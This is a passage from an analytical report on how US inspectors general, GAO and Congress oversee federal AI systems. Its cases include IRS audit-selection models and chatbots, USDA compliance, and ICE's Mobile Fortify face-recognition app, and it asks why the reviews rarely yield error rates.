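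The inspectors also scored USDA on seven requirements of M-25-21. The department met four by appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a compliance plan, an AI strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI. Of the seven requirements, only the safeguards would have produced evidence about how a system behaves.

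USDA received a passing mark for publishing its inventory of AI systems, even though USDA OIG could not verify that the inventory was complete or accurate. The department compiles it by asking the owners of AI systems once a year what they have, so a system is left off if its owner does not answer.

USDA agreed to all four recommendations, with target dates between June 30 and December 31, 2026. To close them, the technology office has to submit documents such as an impact assessment template, a new regulation and a purchasing checklist. The checklist should catch AI that USDA buys on purpose, and the department promised a separate review of authorized systems for AI that arrives inside software it already owns. An IG could see all of this paperwork and close the recommendations without anyone having tested a model. USDA told the inspectors that it was exploring a contract for outside testing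 and validation of AI products, which would come closer to showing how the products perform, but it had no final date for the contract as of March 2026.

### Missing test records at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reported in September 2026 that four of five AI uses it examined "did not have any testing documentation" (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The fifth had documents describing numerous testing procedures.

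This is a compliance finding about records of data-quality checks on the four IRS models. IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to document or standardize them. The finding does not prove that the IRS deployed untested models, and it leaves open whether the checks were any good. Without records, an outsider cannot tell whether the checks took place.

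Data quality checks can show that the information going into a model is complete and suitable for the purpose, but they do not show whether the model picks the right people, which matters most to taxpayers. Even in the well-documented case, records of these checks would not by themselves give Congress an error rate. The auditors warned that the lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs", but Bracken does not mention any such output among their results.

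The auditors also found weaknesses in how the IRS manages the risks of high-impact AI. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The IRS agreed with the recommendations. It said it had already standardized its data checks and would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for the safeguards. The IRS policy on AI governance also calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. Those reviews would give the IG more substantial evidence to audit if reviewers look at the systems' outputs as well as the forms.

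### When auditors go after performance

An earlier report by the same IG, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (TIGTA, 2025), tried to determine how effective some of the IRS's AI models were at choosing tax returns for audit. The models cover individuals, large partnerships and corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. They learn from current returns, without using past audits as examples of cheating. The model for individuals, for instance, learns how the lines of a return normally relate to one another and uses that to detect returns that may be wrong.

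The IRS can judge such models by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the return. A high rate means that the agency is wasting staff time and putting people who filed correctly through needless audits. If AI selects returns better than the old methods did, the rate should fall. TIGTA's audit began with a question about performance, but it found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models performed better than earlier methods or met their objectives, so its finding was about compliance.

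The only benefit IRS managers quantified came from saving labor. They said that automating an early step in selecting individual returns had freed 14 employees to conduct audits, and they estimated that the extra audits could bring in about $26.1 million a year in additional tax assessments. That benefit would be the same if the model chose returns only as well as the people it replaced, and it could hide somewhat worse choices by the model.

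Even an auditor with full access will find it hard to compare an AI model fairly with an older method. IRS management told TIGTA that audits ending in no change tend to close faster than others, so a new model's early results will look worse than its final ones. Comparing those early results with an older method's finished audits would understate the model's relative performance. The no-change rate also leaves out returns that the model wrongly passed over. The IRS agreed to set up a plan for measuring performance, subject to staffing and new guidance expected from the Treasury Department.

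For TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), auditors tested an automated chatbot on the IRS website themselves rather than wait for the agency's figures. The chatbot answers questions about unpaid taxes and missing returns. In March 2025, the auditors worked through 206 of its "process flows", each a path from the opening menu to the closing survey. In 29 of them, or 14 percent, they found responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a link to a form with no instructions for filling it in.

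The auditors then typed 53 terms into the chatbot's search box. For 44 of them (83 percent), the chatbot either failed to recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code. These are performance findings, based on counting failures in the chatbot's responses.

The 83 percent figure counts every search term equally, however often people type it, so it doesn't measure the share of taxpayers' questions that go wrong. To estimate that share, an auditor would have to weight the terms by how often people enter them. But the test did show that the search box barely worked. The IRS might have found this itself if it had checked, but it had no performance measures for its chat applications. It asked users at the end of a chatbot session whether the information had helped, but neither collected nor reviewed their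 answers.

The agency's own statistics would have been a poor substitute for the test. Reports on the live chats, in which employees take over from the chatbot, showed one person handling as many as 603 conversations at once, although the system allowed only three. The IRS agreed that the figure was wrong. TIGTA caught the problem by comparing the statistics with chat transcripts and managers' accounts of the system's limits. An IG using an agency's performance data on an AI system will need to check the data in the same way.

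The auditors also compared the chatbot's two language versions and found a difference in service between groups. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could only pick from the menu. This may have made little practical difference, because the English search box performed so badly, but the auditors needed no demographic data or statistical expertise to find it.

This chatbot was unusually easy to test. It is on a public website, so the auditors did not need special access. Its answers are preprogrammed, and IRS officials said that it does not use generative AI. The auditors could therefore test each question once and expect the same answer every time, whereas VA GPT may write a good note on one attempt and leave out an allergy on the next. Most of the chatbot's faults, such as broken links, were also easy to recognize without medical training or a threshold for acceptable errors.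 M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI but sets no acceptable error rate, so an IG who found one serious mistake per hundred VA GPT notes would have to argue separately that this was too many.

Inspectors general can also be slow to publish their findings. TIGTA told the IRS about the faults in June 2025, three months after the test, but did not publish its report until June 2026. A generative tool can change a great deal in the 15 months between test and publication. VA's Copilot Chat gained web search between the inspectors' review and their final report, so even a careful measurement of its errors might have been out of date by the time Congress read it.

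The IRS says it has fixed the broken links and the chatbot's word bank, and has asked its vendor for a Spanish-language search box. TIGTA could check the repairs by entering the same 53 terms again.

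## What does the Government Accountability Office find?

GAO mostly finds weaknesses in how agencies manage AI, such as incomplete inventories, staff losses and unclear responsibilities. Its audit of AI at the IRS took almost two years and was published in March 2026. GAO reported no tests of any model in that audit, although it instructs auditors to run such tests in its guide to auditing AI.

### From a request to a recommendation

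GAO's October 2026 review of AI oversight at the Pentagon began with an instruction in a Senate committee's report on a defense bill. Two House members, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, requested the IRS audit. Sewell is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Ways and Means Committee's oversight subcommittee. Minority members rarely control subpoenas, so a GAO audit is one of the few ways they can get trained investigators inside an agency.

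The auditors then turn the request into specific objectives and, like an IG's team, choose the criteria for judging the agency. When Sewell and Sánchez asked for a review of the IRS's use of AI, GAO's objectives were to assess how the agency used AI and how changes in its resources might affect that work, whether its AI inventory was accurate and complete, and how it managed its AI investments. None of these objectives required the auditors to find out how often a model was wrong.

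Government auditing standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for findings. In the IRS audit, GAO relied on the agency's inventories from 2022 to 2025, its policies and other documents, and interviews with officials. The auditors tested the inventory data for blank fields, possible duplicates and conflicting dates.

Agencies comment on GAO's draft reports before publication, as they do in an IG's review, and their responses can change the final report. The IRS issued a new AI policy in February 2026 while it was reviewing a GAO draft, so GAO narrowed one recommendation to cover only the IRS's internal communications.

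GAO tracks each recommendation on its website. In April 2026 it listed all eight of its recommendations to the IRS as open and expected a progress letter from the agency in the fall. The IRS had agreed with all eight, but by December 2025 it had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports that dealt with its uses of AI. If an agency does not act, GAO can ask Congress to order it to, as GAO did in the Pentagon review.

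### The 2021 framework

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021 as a guide for agencies that build or buy AI and for the people who audit them. GAO drew on 34 interviews, 68 publications and a forum of 23 experts, and it treated a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources called it important. The framework has 31 practices in four parts. For each practice, it lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview.

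| Part | Typical question | Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (9 practices) | Are goals and responsibilities clear, and do staff have the right skills? | Strategic plans, organizational charts, job descriptions, risk plans | Weak management that could lead to faults |
| Data (8) | Are the data accurate, and do they represent the people the system serves? | Records of data sources, reliability assessments, samples of training data | Likely causes of error and bias |
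| Performance (9) | Does the system work as intended, and equally well for different groups? | Models, code, outputs, test results | Error and bias in the system's behavior |
| Monitoring (5) | Does the agency notice when performance declines, and correct it? | Monitoring results, statistical tests, change logs | Faults that develop after deployment |

The performance part contains the most direct check on behavior. Auditors collect the model and its code, run test cases through it and calculate measures such as precision and recall. Suppose a model examines 1,000 tax returns, of which 100 contain errors. It flags 80 returns, and 60 of those contain errors. Its precision, the share of flagged returns that contain errors, is 75 percent. Its recall, the share of returns with errors that it flagged, is 60 percent. If the IRS audited all 80 flagged returns, the no-change rate would be 25 percent.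 Recall is harder to measure because it requires auditing returns that the model didn't flag.

Auditors can detect bias by comparing a system's performance across demographic groups. Under the data part of GAO's framework, they also run their own statistical analysis on samples of the training data. This may reveal a likely cause of bias, such as too few records from one group, but it does not show that the outputs are biased. The monitoring part covers drift, which happens when new data stop resembling the data the model learned from, or when the relationship between the inputs and the predictions changes. A new tax law could cause drift by changing how people fill in their returns.

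Auditors need the model, or at least a way to query it, to run test cases. GAO therefore advised agencies to include "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" in their vendor contracts. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, so this level of access comes close to white-box access.

GAO's framework does not set an acceptable error rate, which GAO left to depend on how a system is used. The framework is also weak on unsafe autonomy. Auditors collect an agency's procedures for human supervision and its assessments of how work is divided between people and the system, but the framework's audit procedures don't have them compare what a system does with what it is permitted to do.

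GAO does not appear to have revised the framework. Its web page for the framework shows only the June 2021 edition, and its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, still links to that edition. The framework's age is a bigger problem for some systems than for others. Precision and recall still suit a model that sorts tax returns into risky and safe, but they are a poor fit for a chat tool such as VA GPT, because two different medical notes can both be correct.

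### How the IRS uses AI to select returns

GAO reported that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in its first list in August 2022. Of the 126, 77 were still in development. Another breakdown by purpose showed that 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those were in operation.

In most of the compliance tools, a model searches a large volume of tax returns or other data for anomalies or signs of risk. It then produces a risk score or recommends an audit or investigation. An IRS official then reviews the output and decides whether to go ahead.

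An official reviews the model's recommendation before the taxpayer faces an audit, and so has a chance to catch a return that the model wrongly flagged. The official is much less likely to catch a return that the model wrongly scored as low-risk, because no official may ever see it. GAO described the review but did not report how often officials reject a model's recommendation.

GAO also found two IRS fraud-detection tools that make a decision without human review. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft, and a taxpayer it wrongly flags has to wait until an employee reviews the case and decides whether to release the money. A mistake by either tool takes effect before anyone can stop it, although this isn't unsafe autonomy if the IRS authorized the tools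 to act by themselves.

### Tools missing from the inventory

The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. None was in the AI inventory in June 2025, although IRS policy required staff to report all AI uses internally. Officials told GAO that they had found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear about commercial tools, and that they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses to the inventory. GAO suggested that the IRS describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep the sensitive details in a separate one.

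The IRS's AI governance team, which manages the inventory and helps staff follow federal rules, could not have asked for test results on a tool it did not know about.

The IRS pays a company, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities using biometric technology. The officials in charge told GAO they had not known that the service involved AI. The IRS started adding ID.me to its AI inventory after GAO raised the matter in 2025. Other tools may also be missing from it, because about 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses involved contracts and the agency had not examined thousands of its contracting documents for AI.

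GAO found the missing tools by going back to its earlier work on the IRS and interviewing the officials likely to be responsible.

The public could see far fewer of the IRS's AI uses than the auditors could. The IRS had marked 65 of its 126 uses as sensitive or as exempt research. Of the 61 it could have made public, only 25 appeared in the Treasury Department's January 2026 list of individual uses. Officials said that the department or the people responsible for the tools had asked to withhold some of the others. GAO published its own list of the IRS's non-sensitive uses alongside the report, with key details on each.

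Entries that did appear were often incomplete. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of them, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. One problem, which bears directly on accuracy, was that the inventory combined several uses of an IRS model in a single entry. The IRS developed the model to help select returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to select returns for audits aimed at noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries because the units deal with different taxpayers and may face different risks. IRS officials disagreed because the uses have a similar goal.

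GAO has the better argument, since a model that works on one set of taxpayers may work less well on another. The framework includes a similar warning about expanding a system beyond its original use. But GAO did not test whether the model's accuracy differed among the units, so it showed only that the IRS's records of the uses could hide a difference.

### The loss of skilled staff

Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors, and stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused its support for 10 of 11 projects. A hiring freeze kept the IRS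 from replacing these workers, and the agency had not determined which AI skills it needed.

The IRS also weakened its checks on new AI in response to changing federal rules. Under its 2024 policy, a team of experts from several units reviewed each AI use before deployment, and the documents they considered could include a bias risk assessment. The IRS suspended these central reviews in March 2025, leaving oversight to the business units using the AI. It restored central review in February 2026, but only for certain aspects of high-impact uses.

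Staff losses outside the AI teams can affect models too. With fewer enforcement staff, the IRS completes fewer audits and so has fewer results for training its models or checking their predictions. In May 2025 an official said that one team would be unable to validate a new AI use because too few staff were available to collect the audit information. This is the clearest example in GAO's review of a management problem that could let errors go unnoticed.

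### The eight recommendations

GAO recommended that the IRS:

- identify the skills it needs for AI and plan how to fill the gaps;
- check that inventory entries are complete and accurate;
- improve its instructions for the staff who write and review entries;
- tell staff that the inventory rules cover contracted AI and sensitive law enforcement AI;
- find existing contracts that involve AI and inform the people responsible for them of the rules;
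- coordinate AI work among business units to avoid needless duplication;
- require a report on how each AI use supports the agency's strategic goals;
- set performance metrics and require reports on outcomes.

Only the last of these directly calls for evidence of results, and its value depends on which metrics the IRS chooses. GAO's example of a metric was the staff time that AI saves, which has the same weakness as the labor savings that IRS managers reported to TIGTA. The IRS would also need a measure such as the no-change rate. The IRS had already required some technical performance figures for each AI use, but GAO's report did not include them.

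### Why the audit contains no error rates

GAO's methodology section lists inventory checks, document reviews and interviews, but no tests of models. Lack of access does not fully explain this, because GAO obtained technical documentation for many of the AI uses in the IRS's inventory as of June 2024. IRS policy called for such documents to describe the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and the data it used. The auditors used the documents to check whether the inventory named the right business units. GAO did not assess whether the documents were accurate or complete, which "fell outside the scope" of the audit.

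GAO's audit of AI at the IRS ran from April 2024 to March 2026. The IRS issued three AI policies in that time, and the inventory data were nine months old at publication. The agency had already retired some of the tools that GAO examined, including two for modernizing old computer code. A useful test of a model would therefore need to take less time than the audit it is part of.

### AI bought as a service

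Testing becomes harder when a vendor owns the model. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 purchases by the Defense Department, DHS, VA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not show how common any practice is across the government.

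Some agencies bought AI as a product, such as software. Officials also described buying it as a service, in which the vendor supplies AI capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. Under a service contract, the vendor may keep the model and provide the agency with its outputs. If the vendor then updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply to the version in use. An auditor's ability to examine the model will depend heavily on the contract's terms on testing and data rights.

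In some cases a vendor introduced AI to an agency that had set no specific AI requirements. This makes errors harder to judge, because the agency may never have decided what counts as good performance.

GAO found that the four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository run by GSA, but officials said their agencies' policies did not require them to collect it. One agency could therefore omit a testing clause that another had already learned was necessary, which would make the system's errors harder to measure later. All four agreed to GAO's recommendation that they change their policies.

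### Should GAO audit models as well as management?

Critics who want GAO to examine models can cite its own standard. When GAO released its framework in 2021, its chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, told FedScoop that the only way to verify that AI was not biased was "through independent verification", which he said had been largely missing. GAO's IRS audit did not provide that verification. Members of Congress learned that the IRS had lost skilled staff and left tools off its inventory, but not whether any of its 18 operating compliance and fraud tools singled out the wrong taxpayers.

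Other recent GAO reviews of AI have used similar evidence. For a March 2026 report on privacy gaps in OMB's guidance, GAO convened a panel of experts. In an earlier review of generative AI, GAO reported that officials at 10 of 12 agencies thought existing federal policy could hinder adoption. This evidence can help Congress improve the rules, but it has the same limits as the documents and interviews in the IGs' reviews.

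One reason to audit management is that bad management causes many of the faults, and managers can fix it. Ariga (2023) later told a Senate committee that managing AI responsibly would be challenging without the necessary skills. The IRS team, for example, lacked the staff to validate a new AI use. A management audit can also cover all 126 uses at once, while auditors who test one model learn little about the other 125.

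GAO's work at the IRS also improved the agency's AI inventory before the report came out. In fall 2024 the auditors noticed, without having to test a model, that the inventory contained wrong deployment dates, which the IRS was using to schedule AI reviews. After GAO pointed out the errors, the IRS corrected them and could then prioritize reviews and meet OMB's requirements.

These are good reasons to audit management, but the models still need testing. Better staffing and a complete inventory make the IRS more likely to find errors, but Congress cannot learn from them how many errors the agency's models make now. The benefits also depend on whether the IRS acts on GAO's advice, which it has often been slow to do.

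GAO tests AI in some of its work. In November 2026 it published the results of covert tests that used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. An agency's internal model is harder to access than a public platform, but GAO could use its management audits to decide which internal models to examine. The IRS model that moved from research audits to other business units would be a good candidate. GAO could use records of finished audits to compare the no-change rates for the returns the model selected in each unit, without examining the model itself. A much higher rate in one unit would be a reason to investigate whether the model suits the taxpayers there.

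## What do letters, document requests and hearings bring out?

Letters and hearings have revealed little about how agencies' AI systems behave. In 2025 members of Congress asked detailed technical questions about Mobile Fortify, the phone app that ICE officers use to identify people by their faces. Most of the facts that have since emerged came from leaks, a records request, the AI use case inventory and an official's testimony. ICE does not appear to have published how often the app names the wrong person.

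### How Congress learned about Mobile Fortify

An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingers, and the app sends the images to CBP, whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches and biographical details. ICE put the app into operation on May 20, 2025, according to its entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Eight days later, ICE's deportation staff received a message that the app was "in beta testing and available for use", according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers demand answers on ICE facial recognition app as oversight fight intensifies*.

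The public first heard of the app in June 2025, when the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked ICE emails in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. A month later, the site described a user manual for the app. According to the manual, the app could search 200 million images, and its "super query" lets an officer search several databases at once for people, vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms.

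After these reports, three Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, and asked for answers by September 16. They cited the site's reporting and had a copy of a similar email, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*. Markey (2025) and eight other senators sent their own questions to ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, on September 11. ICE missed their deadline of October 2. At the end of that month, 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples' Faces on the Street* drew attention to videos of agents using the technology. Four of the senators, who had still received no response, wrote again on November 3.

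DHS gave some answers in January 2026, in the yearly inventory it had to publish anyway. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* noted that the inventory was the first official confirmation that the app relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC. ICE classed the app as high-impact but, eight months after deployment, still listed its testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeal process as "in progress".

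Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine then asked the DHS inspector general, in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated January 29, whether DHS keeps a record of false positives from biometric data in the field. They also requested documents showing how many there had been. Cuffari (2026), the inspector general, replied on February 5 that his office had announced an audit of biometric data the day before and that the audit would address a number of their questions.

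The audit is meant to determine how DHS collects biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement, and whether it manages, shares and secures that data according to law and policy. The auditors could answer these compliance questions fully without measuring how often Mobile Fortify is wrong. The inspector general does not appear to have published a report from the audit by early December 2026. In September, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reported that his office had finished a separate audit of airport checkpoints, which found that a vendor could extract travelers' ID images without TSA's knowledge.

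Another open review may address the app's errors more directly. DHS OIG (2026) lists a project on how DHS determines whether the people it detains are US citizens. If officers have detained citizens because of an incorrect match, the case files are a likely place to find evidence of it.

### What each channel produced

The most specific facts about how ICE keeps the images came from a public records request. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* used an internal DHS document obtained through the request to show that ICE does not let people decline a scan and stores the photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. The 15-year figure answers the senators' question about how long ICE keeps what it collects.

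ICE's legal basis remains much less clear. Both groups of lawmakers asked for it, but no legal analysis by ICE appears to be public. The closest public document is a privacy threshold analysis from May 2025, a form that an agency fills in to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. EPIC (2025), a privacy group writing with more than 20 others, pointed out that Mobile Fortify did need an assessment according to the form, but that ICE and CBP privacy officers had judged existing paperwork sufficient. That paperwork includes an older assessment covering people whom ICE is already investigating or may deport, but officers can use the app on anyone they meet.

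Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, and a judge can order an agency to produce it whichever party controls Congress. Court records from Maine show how ICE's information about a person can feed into CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The records are relevant to the senators' question about who else receives the data, but they don't establish what happens to the app's scans.

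The senators also asked whether state and local police had the app. Until December 2025, CBP had offered a different app, Mobile Identify, to police who work with ICE. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. If that happens, an unknown error rate will matter more because many more people will be scanned.

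ICE told lawmakers that a match in Mobile Fortify was a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. This statement about how officers should use the app is more worrying than most of the leaked technical details.

The table lists the main technical questions in the September letters and the answers that have come out through any channel.

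| Question | Asked by | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which databases does the app search? | House members and senators | Largely answered: the user manual named State Department, CBP, FBI and state sources |
| Did ICE test accuracy before deployment, including on blurry, dark or angled images? | Senators | Partly answered: ICE stated in the inventory that it had not tested the matching models, and gave no results |
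| Does ICE check accuracy in the field? | Senators | Partly answered: ICE was still developing its monitoring in January 2026 |
| Did DHS test the app through laminated safety glass outdoors? | House members | No known answer |
| How many possible matches does a typical search return? | House members | No known answer |
| What should officers do when a result conflicts with an identity document? | House members | Partly answered: ICE told lawmakers to treat a match as definitive |
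| How many scans have officers made, and how many identifications were wrong? | Senators | No known figures |

Most of the unanswered questions are about how the systems behave. Leaks and records requests are good at revealing what an agency has written down, such as a manual or a retention period, but they can't reveal an error rate that nobody has calculated.

Biometric Update argues that a minority without subpoena power can still force disclosure through hearings, GAO audits and the publication of agencies' replies. Publication works only if the agencies reply. Even so, the letters put precise questions on the public record, and a future chair can attach the same questions to a subpoena.

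### The misidentification in Oregon

The clearest known failure of Mobile Fortify happened during an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. Authorities scanned a detained woman's face to learn her identity and immigration status, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The public knows about this because 404 Media obtained a CBP official's testimony about it.

This case is hard to reconcile with ICE's description of the results as definitive. At least one of two different names for the same woman had to be wrong, and an officer could have known this without knowing who she was. In its own inventory entry, ICE describes the app's output as "possible matches". CBP, which runs the matching software, checks other sources such as identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to EPIC. A 2023 DHS directive barred enforcement action based solely on face recognition,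 but EPIC had to ask the department whether the directive was still in force.

ICE's position has some merit. A birth certificate usually has no photograph, so it doesn't prove that the person holding it is the person it names. A good match to a passport photo could well be stronger evidence. But the photo match may also be mistaken, so a conflict between the two is a reason to compare them and find out why they differ.

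The senators also cited a case in which ICE held a US citizen in a county jail for 30 hours in April 2025 after an incorrect "biometric confirmation of his identity". ICE did not put Mobile Fortify into operation until May 20, so another system probably failed. The case is evidence that ICE has relied on a wrong biometric match, but it should not count as an error by the app.

One confirmed misidentification is not enough to estimate an error rate. It might be the only one in many thousands of scans, or one of hundreds that nobody outside ICE has heard about.

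### What a better request would name

The senators asked some good questions, including whether ICE tracks identifications that later prove incorrect. Even a "no" would be useful, because it would mean ICE had no basis for saying how accurate the app is in the field.

ICE could answer other questions truthfully without disclosing any test results. The senators asked whether ICE had tested the app, and ICE could say that it had not tested the matching models, because CBP owns and operates them. The House members already knew that CBP had tested Mobile Fortify "in specific scenarios", which they said might differ from ICE's use of it. A better request would ask both agencies for CBP's test reports by name, with the date and software version for each test.

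The committee would also ask for the match threshold of ICE's face-matching app. Face-matching software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match only if the score reaches the threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people who are in the database but also produces more false matches. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold used in testing, and it may not apply in the field if officers use a different one. ICE might object that publishing the threshold would help people evade the app, but the committee can receive it in confidence.

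The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images, six times the figure in the user manual, though the two figures may not count the same thing. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, regardless of database size, a search of 200 million images would produce an average of two false matches, and a search of 1.2 billion would produce 12. A committee should ask how many images a typical search covers. Otherwise, it may be reassured by an error rate from a test on a much smaller database.

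The senators wrote that face recognition is often less reliable for communities of color, but they did not ask for false match rates by group. ICE lists no demographic variables in its inventory entry, so it may not be able to calculate these rates from its own scans. CBP or NEC might have the rates from tests on photographs of people whose race, sex and age the testers knew.

The most useful records would probably be logs of contested stops, where a person disputed the result or showed a document that contradicted it. For each stop, a committee would need the image, the similarity score, the name the app returned, the person's evidence, the officer's decision and the identity ICE finally established. It would also need the total number of scans. If officers made 100,000 scans and ICE confirmed 50 wrong identifications, the known error rate would be one in 2,000. The real rate could be higher,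 because ICE would not have counted mistakes that nobody challenged.

Some errors would be easy to find even if ICE had never investigated a complaint. Investigators could search the log for people whom officers scanned more than once in the same encounter and list the cases in which the scans returned different names. The Oregon misidentification would appear on that list if ICE logs each scan and can link it to the encounter. The committee should therefore ask which fields the log contains and tell ICE to preserve the log until the committee has decided what else it needs.

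### What hearings added

At hearings, members can question officials in person and follow up on vague answers, but two recent hearings revealed little about faults in AI systems.

The first, on September 15, 2025, was a House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee hearing on VA's use of AI. GAO's testimony, *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), reported that VA's AI uses had grown from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. VA had not yet carried out 26 of GAO's recommendations on managing information technology, or one on correcting its AI inventory. The testimony summarized GAO's earlier work and did not reveal a new fault in any VA system.

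Harris also told the subcommittee that VA had reported setting guidelines for appropriate AI use and training its staff. Four weeks later, VA's inspector general began a review that later found the department had given clinicians chat tools without involving its patient safety center. A witness who summarizes finished audits can tell a committee which old problems remain, but she is unlikely to reveal one her office has not yet investigated.

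At the second hearing, on February 10, 2026, the heads of ICE, CBP and US Citizenship and Immigration Services testified under oath before the House Homeland Security Committee. Members had many other subjects to ask about, including the fatal shootings of two US citizens by immigration agents in Minneapolis. The chairman, Andrew Garbarino, limited each member to five minutes.

Representative Lou Correa, one of the three Democrats who had written to Noem about Mobile Fortify, asked Lyons about a video in which an ICE agent told a woman filming him that she would go into a "nice little database". Lyons replied that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens", according to FedScoop's *Acting ICE director denies existence of database tracking US citizens* (2026). Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, said Lyons had either lied under oath or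 did not know what was happening in his agency, because the face scans had to go somewhere.

A third possibility is that Lyons meant "tracking" narrowly. ICE can keep citizens' photos for 15 years without using them to follow anyone's movements. A question based on the privacy document would have been harder to answer so narrowly. For example, Correa could have asked how many photos of US citizens ICE had stored through Mobile Fortify, and who could search them.

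At the hearing, Lyons said that about 3,000 of ICE's roughly 13,000 officers in the field had body cameras. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, gave a figure of about 10,000 for some 20,000 Border Patrol agents and promised to send an exact count later. Video could help settle a dispute over a face scan, but these answers suggest that most ICE scans at the time left none. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, spent much of his five minutes getting the figures (CQ Congressional Transcripts, *House Homeland Security Committee Holds Hearing on ICE-Customs-Citizenship and Immigration*, 2026). The exchanges about databases and cameras revealed neither an error rate nor a new fault in the app.

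The majority also controls who appears. In January, Thompson (2026) had to ask Garbarino to call Lyons as a witness, and complained that officials had appeared before the committee less often in this administration's first year than in that of any other recent administration. House rules do let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day on a subject before the committee. Democrats used this right in April 2026 for the first time in 20 years on that committee, according to Thompson (2026) in *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*. They could invite people whom agents had harmed, but could not compel officials to attend.

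### Why a minority letter cannot compel an answer

A ranking member can propose a subpoena but needs votes from the majority party to pass it. Without a subpoena, an agency that ignores a letter usually faces no legal penalty. At the February hearing, Thompson entered into the record ten letters that ICE and CBP had not answered.

A partial exception is a 1928 law that requires agencies to provide information if any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or five members of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee ask for it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that House members could sue to enforce such a request. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so it is unclear whether a minority could win in court.

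A subpoena creates a legal duty to produce documents or testify. If an official refuses, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and the full chamber can then vote to refer the official for prosecution. Contempt of Congress is a crime that carries up to a year in jail. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withhold information under a presidential claim of executive privilege, a right to keep some government communications confidential.

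Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, but this is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, when another president was in office. A statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but generally not against executive branch officials acting in their official roles. Each chamber can also detain a defiant witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

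Subpoenas still have some use despite these weaknesses, because most disputes end in negotiation and an agency has more reason to negotiate when a court case is possible. A vendor such as NEC has weaker grounds to refuse than an agency does, because executive privilege belongs to the president, not to a contractor.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026; St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will chair the committees in both chambers, which will let them schedule hearings, choose most witnesses and subpoena the records that ICE did not provide in 2025.

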